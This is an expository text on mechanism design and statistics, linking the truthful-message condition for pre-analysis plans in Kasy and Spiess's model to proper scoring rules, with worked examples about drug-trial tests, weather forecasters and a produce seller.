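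The revelation principle can fail. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives the example of Beth, who may buy a crate of produce from Pam. Beth wants to accept fresh or decent produce and reject rotten produce, but she can judge a crate only by its appearance. Pam gains 20 if Beth accepts. With dyes and scents, Pam can make decent produce look fresh or rotten produce look decent at a cost of 10 each, and she can make rotten produce look fresh at a cost of 30.

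If Beth accepts every crate that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 on making rotten produce look decent and come out 10 ahead. Beth does better to accept only crates that look fresh. Pam then spends 10 on making decent produce look fresh, but she doesn't disguise rotten produce, because making it look fresh would cost more than the sale is worth. Beth gets exactly the crates she wants, but only because Pam misrepresents the decent ones. No rule can achieve this if it leads Pam to present every crate as it is.

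The trouble is that rotten produce can profitably pass for decent and decent for fresh, but rotten can't profitably pass for fresh. Andrew Kephart and Vincent Conitzer studied this problem in 2016. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) restates one of their theorems for the case where each disguise is either free or impossible. In that case, the revelation principle holds if and only if the possible disguises are transitive, meaning that whenever type 1 can pass for type 2 and type 2 for type 3, type 1 can also pass for type 3.

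Hiding results is transitive. A company with results from sites 1, 2 and 3 can pass for one with results from sites 1 and 2, which can pass for one with a result from site 1 alone. The first company can also pass for the third directly, by hiding the results from sites 2 and 3.

Bull and Watson use a related condition, which they call evidentiary normality. Each person must have a piece or bundle of evidence that sets them apart from others as much as possible. This holds whenever people can present any combination of the documents they have, since they can then present all of them. It would fail if, say, a journal let each author show only one estimate, because an author with two could not prove that both existed. When the condition fails, the order of moves can matter even within the disclosure stage. Bull and Watson show that it is enough to consider procedures in which people first send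 private messages, then receive private replies, and then show evidence. For example, the editor could ask which estimates exist and then name the one she wants to see.

Kasy and Spiess construct ã directly from the decisions the analyst can obtain with the available data. This construction already includes the limits on what the analyst can claim, so they don't need either of the general results above.

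### If the message comes after the data

Without a pre-data message, the decision-maker cannot use what the analyst knew beforehand. Kasy and Spiess prove in their Proposition 4 that a rule is then implementable exactly when it is monotone and does not depend on the analyst's signal π. With no message, the decision is the maximum of a(X_I, I) over all sets I contained in J, which does not depend on π. Conversely, a monotone rule that ignores π gives the analyst no reason to hide anything.

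A message sent after the data would not help, because the analyst would choose the message and the disclosure together to get the highest decision, and the signal would again play no part in the choice. Companies with different beliefs want different tests before the trial, so their choice of test reveals something about what they believe, but after the trial they all want whichever test rejects on the outcome that occurred.

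In the trial with outcomes Low, Middle and High, a company that chooses its test after seeing the outcome always rejects on Middle and High, and rejects with probability 1/18 on Low. It does so regardless of its prior beliefs. This raised the size of the test from 0.05 to 0.15.

The regulator could bring the size back down to 0.05 by dividing every rejection probability by three. But the company with the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) would then expect to reject with probability

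(0.2 × 1/18 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3 = 0.27,

compared with 0.5 if it commits to the Middle test in advance. She could also impose the Middle test on everyone. That would suit this company, but a company with the belief (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) would expect to reject with probability 0.2, when it could have had 0.5 from the High test.

### When the timing does not matter

If the analyst and the decision-maker want the same thing, the analyst can send the message after seeing the data. In Proposition 3, Kasy and Spiess give both of them the same utility u(A, θ), which can now depend on the truth. The decision-maker promises to take whichever decision has the highest expected utility given the reported signal and the disclosed statistics. If the analyst reports everything honestly, that is also the decision the analyst considers best, so the analyst can't do better by lying. The decision-maker can therefore implement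 the rule she would choose if she knew everything the analyst knows.

This rule doesn't have to be monotone. A bad result from the second site may lower the decision, and an analyst who shares the decision-maker's goals will disclose it anyway.

But an analysis chosen after seeing the data can be invalid even if the researcher has good intentions. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, consider a researcher who only wants to find the truth. This researcher reports everything the pre-analysis plan specifies but adds estimates when the data suggest them. Such departures from plans are very common, and in a 2023 survey the paper cites, 83 percent of experimental economists supported them as long as researchers disclosed them.

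The usual confidence intervals for the added estimates are nevertheless wrong, because readers see these estimates for only some of the possible data sets. Suppose an honest company plans the Middle test but also reports the High test whenever it rejects, because the company thinks readers would want to know. If the drug is ineffective, the High test rejects in only 5 percent of trials, but readers see it only in those trials, so every High test they see is a false rejection.

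Sarfati and Vilfort propose that researchers state which data would have led them to report the extra estimate, and calculate a confidence interval that is valid for those data. They apply the method to a study of sleep among the urban poor. Its researchers had planned to measure daily net savings, but switched to deposits because participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended. The correction ranges from nothing to an economically significant change, depending on the reason for reporting an extra estimate. Researchers who depart from the plan for a reason unrelated to the data, such as a new statistical method, don't need to correct anything.

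Proposition 3 is consistent with this because it concerns people who want the best decision given the data they have. The size of a test and the coverage of a confidence interval also depend on what the researcher would have done with other data, which the conventional formulas leave out.

### Five tests compared

Kasy and Spiess compare five tests in an example with two experimental sites. The first site delivers an estimate with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5, independently. Each delivered estimate is normally distributed around the true effect θ with a standard error of 1. The null hypothesis is that θ is zero or negative. Before sending any message, the analyst knows which estimates are available, but knows nothing else that the decision-maker doesn't.

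- The full-data test combines both estimates and rejects if their sum divided by √2 exceeds 1.645. It serves only as a benchmark, since both estimates are not always available.
- The naive test treats whatever the analyst shows as all the data there are. This is the test that the analyst with the estimates 2.0 and 0.1 could exploit.
- The conservative test is the full-data test, except that it never rejects if an estimate is missing.
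- The best test without a pre-data message depends on the decision-maker's own prior. If she is sure that a real effect would be 0.3, she should ignore the second site and reject when the first estimate exceeds 1.645.
- With a pre-data message, the analyst first states which estimates are available. The decision-maker then applies the most powerful test for those estimates, and never rejects if the analyst fails to deliver one of them.

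The probabilities of rejection below follow from this set-up, counting a trial with no estimates as a failure to reject.

| Test | No effect | Effect of 0.3 | Effect of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data (benchmark) | 0.050 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Naive | 0.075 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Conservative | 0.023 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| First estimate only, no message | 0.045 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| With a pre-data message | 0.048 | 0.09 | 0.31 |

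The naive test goes wrong only when the analyst has both estimates and can choose between showing one or both. In that case it rejects a true null hypothesis with probability 0.11. Among the tests that respect the 5 percent limit and cope with missing data, the one with a message has the highest power in both columns. (A decision-maker who expected an effect of 1 could do somewhat better than 0.23 without a message, by using a different test.)

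The analyst also announces truthfully which estimates they have. Suppose they have both and expect an effect of 0.3. The probability of rejection is 0.11 if they announce both and 0.09 if they announce only the first. An analyst who has only the first estimate but announces both will never get a rejection, because they can't deliver the second.

The differences grow with ten sites, the case mentioned earlier in which the naive test rejects a true null hypothesis close to half the time. The sites' chances of delivering an estimate are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, so an analyst has seven estimates on average, and with seven can choose among 127 different selections to show. By contrast, the conservative test can't reject more than about 2.4 percent of the time, however well the drug works, because all ten estimates are available only that often.

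Kasy and Spiess find that the best test without a message has far more power than the conservative one and stays below the permitted size. The test with a message has considerably more power still, and its size is exactly 0.05. Without a message, the decision-maker has to guess which sites will deliver estimates, and she loses power whenever an estimate her test relies on is missing. A message lets the analyst tell her which estimates will be available.

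## Proper scoring rules from Brier to Gneiting and Raftery

Since 1950, meteorologists and statisticians have studied a condition much like the truthful-message condition for forecasters whose pay depends on their forecasts. They looked for payment formulas that give a forecaster an incentive to report honestly, and eventually found a description that covers all of them.

### Four ways to score a forecast

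Suppose the weather forecaster mentioned earlier believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.7. Her employer pays her according to a scoring rule S(q, x), where q is the distribution she reports and x is the outcome. If she believes the distribution p, she expects the report q to earn

S(q; p) = Σ pₓ S(q, x),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The rule is proper if S(p; p) ≥ S(q; p) for every belief p and every report q. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. (Some writers treat scores as penalties, in which case the forecaster wants a low one.)

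The quadratic score is 2qₓ − Σq². It doubles the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she reported. An honest report of 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain has a sum of squares of 0.58. It earns 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry, so she expects

0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58.

If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she earns 0.98 if it rains but loses 0.62 if it doesn't, and expects only 0.50.

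The linear score is simpler but improper. It equals qₓ, the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If she honestly reports a 0.7 chance of rain, her expected score is again 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but if she claims to be certain of rain, it rises to 0.70.

The logarithmic score is ln qₓ, which is zero for a correct forecast made with certainty and negative otherwise. The zero-one score is 1 if the outcome she called most likely occurs and 0 otherwise, with the 1 split between outcomes she reports as tied. The table gives her expected score under each rule when she believes the probability is 0.7.

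| Reported probability of rain | Quadratic | Linear | Logarithmic | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.66 | −0.76 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The quadratic and logarithmic scores are strictly proper. The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster whose true probability is above 0.5 expects the same score from any report above 0.5.

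A forecaster who misreports under the logarithmic score expects to lose

Σ pₓ ln pₓ − Σ pₓ ln qₓ = Σ pₓ ln(pₓ/qₓ).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For a belief of 0.7 and a report of 0.9, it is about 0.15. Under the quadratic score, the loss for the same belief and report is the sum of the squared differences, 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

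### From weather reports to a theorem

Border's *Convexity and incentive design* traces attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905. An American critic, E. B. Garriott, objected that "our public insist upon having our forecasts expressed concisely and in unequivocal terms". In 1950 the meteorological statistician Glenn Brier proposed scoring such forecasts by their squared errors. Brier's penalty is 1 minus the quadratic score above, so a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 before a wet day has a penalty of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. I. J. Good introduced the logarithmic score in 1952.

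The computer scientist John McCarthy described all proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956 but gave no proof. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem behind the paper. A client wants to pay a weatherman so that he reports his real probabilities and runs the experiments the client would choose. McCarthy's solution was to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair bet on the weather, at the odds that held before any experiment. The bet doesn't depend on the weatherman's report, so it gives him no reason to lie. It is also worth zero on average whatever experiments he runs, so it doesn't change which experiments are worth their cost. The letter also mentions an error, which McCarthy had never fully understood, that Gleason had found in the case of only two kinds of weather.

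Hendrickson and Buehler gave a full proof in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits them with extending the result to distributions on the real line that have a density. Winkler and Murphy seem to have coined the name "proper scoring rules" in 1968.

### Savage's expert and the schedule of offers

Leonard Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* appeared in December 1971, a month after he died. Sono's *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006) quotes and discusses its last section, where Savage considers how people might use the mathematics of the earlier sections.

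A personal probability expresses how strongly a particular person believes something. Savage mainly wanted to obtain such probabilities from experts, such as a weatherman's probability of rain or a geologist's probability that there is oil at the bottom of a deep hole. He also wanted their expectations, such as the average yield of a well, weighted by the geologist's own probabilities. He thought people need help to find out what they believe, because opinions are vague and a first answer often changes on reflection. Those who had practised with scoring rules generally felt that the practice made them quicker and more accurate.

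One of his suggestions is to offer the geologist shares in the well at various prices. The same method works for the weather forecaster. Her employer offers her ten tickets that each pay $1 if it rains, at prices of $0.05, $0.15 and so on up to $0.95. Each ticket is worth $0.70 to her, so she buys the seven priced below that. She spends $2.45 and expects to receive $4.90, a gain of $2.45. Buying the next two tickets would cut her expected gain to $2.25. The employer learns from her purchases that her probability is between 0.65 and 0.75.

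To get an exact figure, the employer spreads the tickets evenly over all prices between 0 and 1. The forecaster names a number r and buys every ticket priced below it. Write x = 1 if it rains and x = 0 if it doesn't. With one unit of tickets in total, she gains

rx − r²/2,

and if her probability of rain is p, she expects

rp − r²/2 = p²/2 − (r − p)²/2.

The last term is what she loses by naming a number other than p. This is the quadratic score in another form. If the employer multiplies her gain by four, then adds 1 when it stays dry and subtracts 1 when it rains, the payment is 2qₓ − Σq². The added amounts don't depend on her report, so they don't change which report is best for her. For the same reason, an employer can add a constant to a proper score to raise the forecaster's average pay to an acceptable wage.

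The same calculation works when x is not limited to 0 or 1. If x is the profit from a well and each share pays x, the geologist does best to report the profit they expect, provided the schedule of prices covers it. The schedule therefore reveals the geologist's expectation without requiring them to report the whole distribution.

The employer can also offer more tickets at some prices than at others. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the technical report behind their 2007 article of the same title, restates a 1989 theorem by Schervish that covers this case. In terms of tickets, every proper score for a yes-or-no event comes from some such schedule, up to fixed payments and technical conditions on continuity. The score is strictly proper if there are tickets in every interval of prices. The quadratic score has the same number of tickets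 at every price. The logarithmic score has a density of 1/(t(1 − t)) at price t, so its tickets are concentrated near 0 and 1, where overconfident people make their mistakes. The zero-one score has tickets only at a price of 0.5, so it can reveal only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below 0.5.

Savage saw a problem with using any of these rules for experts whose advice influences decisions. If the company drills only when the geologist is optimistic, nobody finds out whether a pessimistic report was right, so the company can't base the geologist's pay for that report on the outcome. The same problem arises when a doctor advises against surgery or an admissions officer rejects a student. Savage thought the company might get around this by giving the geologist a small share of all its profits and losses, and he noted that one can view every proper score as a share in a real or imaginary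 business. Kasy and Spiess's model avoids this problem because the data arrive whatever the analyst has reported.

### A curve and its tangents

Savage remarked that there are as many proper scoring rules for three outcomes as there are convex functions on a triangle, where each point represents a probability distribution over the outcomes. With two outcomes, the triangle becomes a line from 0 to 1, and one can draw the rule on paper.

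Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes p. For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, this is

G(p) = p² + (1 − p)²,

a U-shaped curve that equals 1 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. To find the scores for a report of q, draw the line that touches the curve at q. The height of this line at the right-hand end is the payment if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand end is the payment if it doesn't. In symbols, with G′(q) for the slope of the line,

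S(q, yes) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q),

S(q, no) = G(q) − qG′(q).

At q = 0.7 the curve has height 0.58 and slope 0.8. The tangent reaches 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.82 on the right and 0.58 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.02 on the left, the same two payments as before.

The height of the tangent at q above any belief p is the average of its two end heights, with weights p and 1 − p. This is the score a forecaster who believes p expects from reporting q. If she reports p, her tangent touches the curve directly above her belief, and she expects G(p). If she reports anything else, her tangent lies below the curve at p, so she expects a lower score. For example, suppose she believes 0.7 but reports 0.9. The tangent at 0.9 touches the curve at height 0.82 and has slope 1.6. Above 0.7 its height is 0.82 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.50, which is 0.08 lower than the curve.

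If the curve has a straight stretch, the same line touches it all along that stretch, so every belief there leads to the same payments. Savage observed that a person then has no positive reason to distinguish between those beliefs. The zero-one score has a V-shaped curve with two straight pieces. The curve has no single tangent at the corner, but many lines touch it there without rising above it, and any of them can be used to set the payments at that point. Mathematicians call the slope of such a line a subgradient.

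### The proof for finitely many outcomes

With m possible outcomes, q is a list of m probabilities, G is a surface over all such lists, and a flat plane replaces the tangent line. A subgradient G′(q) is now a list of m numbers such that, for every p,

G(p) ≥ G(q) + Σ G′ᵢ(q)(pᵢ − qᵢ).

Gneiting and Raftery's version of the theorem, which they credit to McCarthy and Savage, covers scores that are finite, except that a forecaster may lose an infinite amount if an outcome occurs to which she gave probability zero. Such a rule is proper if and only if there is a convex function G, with a subgradient at every q, such that

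S(q, i) = G(q) + G′ᵢ(q) − Σ G′ⱼ(q)qⱼ.

It is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex, which means that it has no straight stretches.

Suppose first that the scores have this form. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects the average of S(q, i) with weights pᵢ, which is

G(q) + Σ G′ᵢ(q)(pᵢ − qᵢ).

This expected score is the height above p of the plane that touches the surface at q. The plane never rises above the surface, so she expects at most G(p), and exactly G(p) if she reports honestly. If G is strictly convex, the plane touches the surface only at q, because a second point of contact would make the surface straight between the two points.

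For the converse, let S be any proper rule and let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the belief is p. For a fixed report q, the expected score Σ pᵢS(q, i) is linear in p, so its graph is a plane. Because the rule is proper, G(p) is the largest of these expected scores over all reports q. G is therefore a maximum of linear functions, which makes it convex. The plane for q lies nowhere above G and touches it at p = q, so the scores S(q, 1), …, S(q, m) form a subgradient of G at q. Substituting them into the formula gives the same scores back. If the rule is strictly proper, the plane for q touches G only at p = q, so G is strictly convex.

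The last term in the formula is easy to overlook. The quadratic score has G(q) = Σq², whose ordinary slopes are 2qᵢ. Paying the forecaster only those slopes would give her twice the linear score, which is improper. Subtracting Σ G′ⱼ(q)qⱼ = 2Σq² and adding G(q) gives 2qᵢ − Σq², which makes honesty optimal. Border explains that the term is needed because reported probabilities always add up to 1, so adding the same number to every slope doesn't affect the subgradient inequality. That number does change the forecaster's pay, and it may vary with her report.

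The formula also shows how much a forecaster gains from learning more before she reports. Suppose she can look at a satellite picture that will move her belief from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability. Under the quadratic score she expects 0.58 without the picture and (0.82 + 0.50)/2 = 0.66 with it. Free information can't lower her expected score because that score is a convex function of her belief. The pilot study couldn't lower the company's best expected power for the same reason.

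How much she gains depends on how sharply G curves near her belief, and Savage used this to distinguish between proper rules. A perfectly rational forecaster gives the same answer under all of them, but a real one has to make an effort, and she will think less carefully about the probability that a match ends in a tie if little money depends on it. An employer who cares mainly about whether the home team will win could offer a small contract on the tie and a larger one that pays nothing in a tie, which together still form a proper score. Savage hoped that small or symbolic payments would be enough, partly because people who dislike risk distort their answers when the sums are large.

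### Outcomes on a continuous scale

A temperature can take infinitely many values, and so can a drug trial's estimate of an effect. Gneiting and Raftery prove a theorem that covers these cases and any other set of outcomes. The forecaster reports a distribution Q from some class of distributions, which must contain every mixture of its members. They assume that an honest report always has a finite expected score, while a false one may have an expected score of minus infinity. The rule is proper for the class if and only if there is a convex function G on it such that

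S(Q, x) = G(Q) + G\*(Q, x) − ∫ G\*(Q, y) dQ(y).

The function G\*(Q, ·), which they call a subtangent, does the work of the list of slopes. For every distribution P in the class, it satisfies

G(P) ≥ G(Q) + ∫ G\*(Q, y) d(P − Q)(y).

The proof is the same as for finitely many outcomes, except that integrals replace the sums. McCarthy's result required a finite list of outcomes, and Hendrickson and Buehler's required densities. Gneiting and Raftery's requires neither, which matters for quantities such as rainfall, because a rainfall forecast usually gives a positive probability to exactly zero and spreads the rest over a continuous range.

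Their theorem also makes the class of permitted distributions part of the definition, since a rule can be strictly proper for one class and merely proper for a larger one. The continuous ranked probability score is an example. It takes the squared error of the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most y, adds up these errors over all thresholds y, and puts a minus sign on the total. This score is proper for all distributions on the real line and strictly proper for those with a finite mean.

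This score gives a smaller penalty to forecasts that put more probability near the outcome. If the temperature turns out to be 23 degrees, a forecaster who predicted exactly 20 gets a penalty of 3 degrees, while one who predicted a normal distribution around 20 with a standard deviation of 2 gets about 2.0. If the temperature had been exactly 20, the first would have had no penalty and the second about 0.5. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability or density that the forecast gave to the value that occurs. With three or more outcomes, it is the only strictly proper score with this property, apart from changes of scale and added terms that don't depend on the forecast.

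The linear score also fails on a continuous scale, where it equals the density the forecaster reported at the observed value. If she believes the value follows a standard normal distribution and reports that honestly, her expected score is about 0.28. If she instead reports a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5, her expected score rises to about 0.38, even though she believes there is a 62 percent chance that the value will fall outside this range.

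Statisticians have also adopted improper rules without noticing that they reward false certainty. Under one criterion for choosing between models, the penalty is the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast's mean, plus the forecast's variance. A forecaster who believes in a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 expects a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8 if she reports those beliefs, but only 4 if she claims to be certain of 20.

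*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2019) shows that, under the usual conditions, one can make any improper scoring rule proper by scoring each forecaster as if she had submitted the report that maximizes her expected score under her stated belief. Applied to the linear score, this produces the zero-one score, because the best report puts all the probability on the most likely outcome. As with the revelation principle, the new rule makes honesty optimal but keeps the faults of the original. The employer still cannot reward a forecaster for distinguishing 0.7 from 0.9.

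### Honest, calibrated and accurate

Properness is a property of a scoring rule, not of a forecaster, and an honest forecaster's beliefs may still be poor.

A forecaster is calibrated if her forecasts match how often the events happen, so that it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she says 0.7. If it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she believes and honestly reports 0.9, her average quadratic score on those days is 0.50, while a calibrated colleague who says 0.7 for the same days averages 0.58. If she knew about her error, she would score better by saying 0.7, but she would then also believe 0.7.

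Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful either. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is calibrated and has an average score of 0.58. Another forecaster, also calibrated, says 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest. Her average is 0.82 because her forecasts are sharper, meaning they concentrate more probability on fewer outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. In slides on the subject, Gneiting notes that scoring rules address both calibration and sharpness but cover only one part of checking forecasts.

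Savage imagined a "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually happens and to nothing else. If this expert gave rain a probability of 0.01 before every wet day and 0.99 before every dry one, the quadratic score would be −0.96 each time, close to the worst possible. Yet a listener who had noticed the pattern could predict the weather perfectly. A decision-maker may therefore learn a great deal from reports she would never adopt as her own beliefs.

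Comparing forecasters in different places is also difficult because some climates are easier to predict than others. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this adjustment usually makes a proper score improper. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for skill scores based on Brier's rule, the gain from dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

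Two strictly proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose an event happens on 10 percent of days, and one forecaster always gives it a probability of 0.0001 while another always gives it 0.3. Under the quadratic score, the first averages 0.80 and the second 0.74. Under the logarithmic score, the first averages −0.92 and the second −0.44, so the order reverses. A forecaster who always said 0.1 would score higher than both under either rule.

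## Why the two conditions are the same

The truthful-message condition compares what an analyst expects from an honest report with what they expect from a false one. To set it beside the definition of a proper scoring rule, take any decision rule ā and let

S(π′, π) = E[v(ā(π′, X_J, J)) | π]

be the utility that an analyst with signal π expects after reporting the signal π′. As before, J lists the statistics the analyst obtains, X_J gives their values, and v is the analyst's utility from the decision. The formula assumes that the analyst discloses everything, which is the job of the monotonicity condition.

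### Matching the terms

In this notation, the truthful-message condition is S(π′, π) ≤ S(π, π) for all signals π and π′. A scoring rule is proper if S(q; p) ≤ S(p; p) for every belief p and report q. The two inequalities are the same, with π in place of p and π′ in place of q.

| | Analyst | Weather forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Predictive distribution P_π | Distribution p |
| Report | Signal π′ | Distribution q |
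| Outcome | Available statistics and their values, (X_J, J) | Rain or no rain, x |
| Reward | Utility of the decision, v(ā(π′, X_J, J)) | Payment, S(q, x) |
| Expected reward | S(π′, π) | S(q; p) |
| Honesty is optimal | S(π′, π) ≤ S(π, π) | S(q; p) ≤ S(p; p) |

The analyst's outcome includes which statistics are available as well as their values. In the earlier comparison of five tests, an analyst who announced which estimates were available was in effect forecasting J with certainty.

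The forecaster's employer can choose the payments purely to encourage honesty, because she makes her own decisions separately. In *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) study a portfolio manager in this position, who pays an analyst to research a company and then uses the report to decide whether to buy its shares. They prove that the manager loses nothing by considering only proper scoring rules. Kasy and Spiess's decision-maker has no separate payment to offer, so a single function must both keep the analyst honest and produce the decisions she wants.

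### From planes to a convex surface

Kasy and Spiess state the equivalence as their Proposition 2. Write x for an outcome (X_J, J), and suppose that there are finitely many outcomes. The truthful-message condition holds for all signals if and only if there is a convex function G of the predictive distribution, with a subgradient G′, such that G(P_π) = S(π, π) for every possible signal and

S(π′, π) = G(P_π′) + Σ G′(P_π′, x)(P_π(x) − P_π′(x)).

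This is Savage's formula for a proper score, averaged over the outcomes. The proof is the same as for ordinary forecasts, with an extra step showing that the analyst's expected utility is linear in the predictive distribution.

Fix a report π′. The decision rule then gives the analyst a definite utility for each outcome, s(π′, x) = v(ā(π′, x)). An analyst with signal π weights these utilities by their own probabilities and expects

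S(π′, π) = Σ P_π(x) s(π′, x).

The analyst's expected utility from a given report depends on the true signal only through P_π, and it is linear in P_π. This assumes that the analyst maximises expected utility and cares only about the decision. For each report, the graph of expected utility over the set of predictive distributions is therefore a plane.

If honesty is optimal, G equals the highest of these planes at each possible belief. G is therefore convex, and the utilities s(π, x) form a subgradient of G at P_π.

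Conversely, if the formula holds, the subgradient inequality gives S(π′, π) ≤ G(P_π) = S(π, π), which is the truthful-message condition.

None of these steps requires the reward to be money. A decision-maker who knows v can also turn a proper score into a decision rule by taking the decision whose utility equals the score. There is at most one such decision, because v always rises with the decision. The method works only if every score equals the utility of some available decision. For a yes-or-no decision with v(A) = A, every score has to lie between 0 and 1.

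### The surface for the three-outcome trial

In the trial with outcomes Low, Middle and High, the regulator promised each company whichever corner test was best for the belief it reported. An honest company with the belief P = (p_Low, p_Middle, p_High) therefore expects to reject with probability

G(P) = max(p_Low/18, p_Middle, p_High).

The test that never rejects does not appear, because another test always does better. The surface has three flat pieces, one for each remaining test. On the Middle piece, for example, G equals p_Middle, so its slopes are 0 for Low, 1 for Middle and 0 for High. These slopes are the rejection probabilities of the Middle test, so the test is the subgradient.

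The table shows what four companies expect from each test. In each row, an honest report leads to the test with the highest number, which is G.

| Company's belief (Low, Middle, High) | Low test | Middle test | High test | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.017 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.053 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.053 |
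| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The gap between G and another number in the row is the power a company loses by reporting a belief that leads to that number's test. The company loses no power if a false report still leads to the best test.

The last company in the table is certain that its drug has no effect, and it expects the same from all three tests. The three pieces of the surface meet at this belief, where the surface is also lowest. G can't be lower anywhere else, because the regulator's limit on size would also allow a test that rejects with probability 0.05 whatever the outcome.

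The size of a test is its expected power for a company that is certain the drug has no effect, which is the height of the test's plane above the belief (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). No plane rises above G, so the regulator can limit the size of the test to 0.05 after every report, honest or not, by keeping G at or below 0.05 at this point.

### A convex surface is not enough

A scoring rule can reward lies even when G, the expected score from honest reporting, is convex. For example, the linear and quadratic scores both give an honest forecaster who believes the probability of rain is p an expected score of p² + (1 − p)², but only the quadratic score is proper. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that for a rule to be proper, G must be convex and the scores must form a subgradient of G.

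The same thing can happen with tests. Suppose the regulator wants to use a company's whole report (q_Low, q_Middle, q_High), not just to pick out the best corner test. She rejects on Middle with probability q_Middle, on High with probability q_High and on Low with probability q_Low/18. This proportional rule has a size of exactly 0.05 after every report, because 18 × q_Low/18 + q_Middle + q_High = 1. An honest company expects to reject with probability

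p_Low²/18 + p_Middle² + p_High²,

which is a convex function of its belief. For the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), this comes to 0.34. But the company can raise its chance to 0.50 by claiming to be certain of Middle. The plane for an honest report meets the surface at the company's belief but cuts through it instead of touching it from below.

### Choosing a test or reporting a belief

A regulator who uses the corner tests can ask a company for its belief and pick the test herself, or she can show the company the tests and let it choose. Kasy and Spiess prove in their Proposition 1 that these two procedures can implement the same decision rules. If the decision depends on a message of any kind, the decision-maker can list the decision rule that follows each message and let the analyst choose from the list. If she starts with a menu, she can treat the analyst's choice as the message. Either way,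 the analyst chooses among the same functions from data to decisions.

Kasy and Spiess equate choosing from a menu with how researchers use pre-analysis plans in practice. A researcher who files a plan normally names an analysis rather than submitting a probability for every possible data set. A reader can infer that this analysis suited the researcher's beliefs better than the other permitted analyses.

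The decision-maker can also keep the menu simple. Kasy and Spiess consider, for example, plans with a set of statistics and a threshold, where the decision-maker rejects if the analyst discloses all the statistics and their sum reaches the threshold. A shorter menu doesn't give anyone a reason to lie, but it can reduce the analyst's power. If the regulator withdraws the High test, G becomes max(p_Low/18, p_Middle). The company with the belief (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) still can't do better than report honestly, but the probability of rejection it expects falls from 0.50 to 0.20.

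The link between choices and scores is not specific to tests. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, prove what they call a revelation principle for decision problems. Take any set of decisions and any utility u(d, x) from taking decision d when x happens. For each belief q, let d\*(q) be the decision with the highest expected utility. Then

S(q, x) = u(d\*(q), x)

is a proper scoring rule, because a false report can only lead to a decision that suits someone else's belief.

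For example, suppose a commuter gets a utility of 7 from taking an umbrella, whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives her 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. She should take the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 0.3. Now suppose that she only reports a probability, and an assistant packs her bag accordingly. If she believes 0.5 and says so, she gets 7. If she reports 0.1, the assistant leaves the umbrella out and she expects only 5. Her expected-score function is

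G(p) = max(7, 10(1 − p)),

which has the same construction as the surface for the trial.

Chen and Waggoner also show that every convex function G is the best expected utility in some decision problem, an idea they trace to Savage. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) gives the same construction with losses in place of utilities. Reporting and choosing still differ in practice, because a report may need a probability for each of very many outcomes, while choosing from a short menu only requires naming an option.

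Properization, described earlier as a repair for improper scores, is the same construction. In the general version that Brehmer and Gneiting discuss, it can start from any set of actions, not only a set of forecasts. The forecaster reports a belief and is scored as if she had taken the best action given that belief.

Properizing the regulator's proportional rule produces the corner tests again. Under that rule, a company does best to claim certainty about the outcome with the largest value among p_Low/18, p_Middle and p_High. For the company with the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), that outcome is Middle, so it gets the Middle test. If the regulator applies the best exaggeration for each company, honesty becomes optimal and G becomes max(p_Low/18, p_Middle, p_High).

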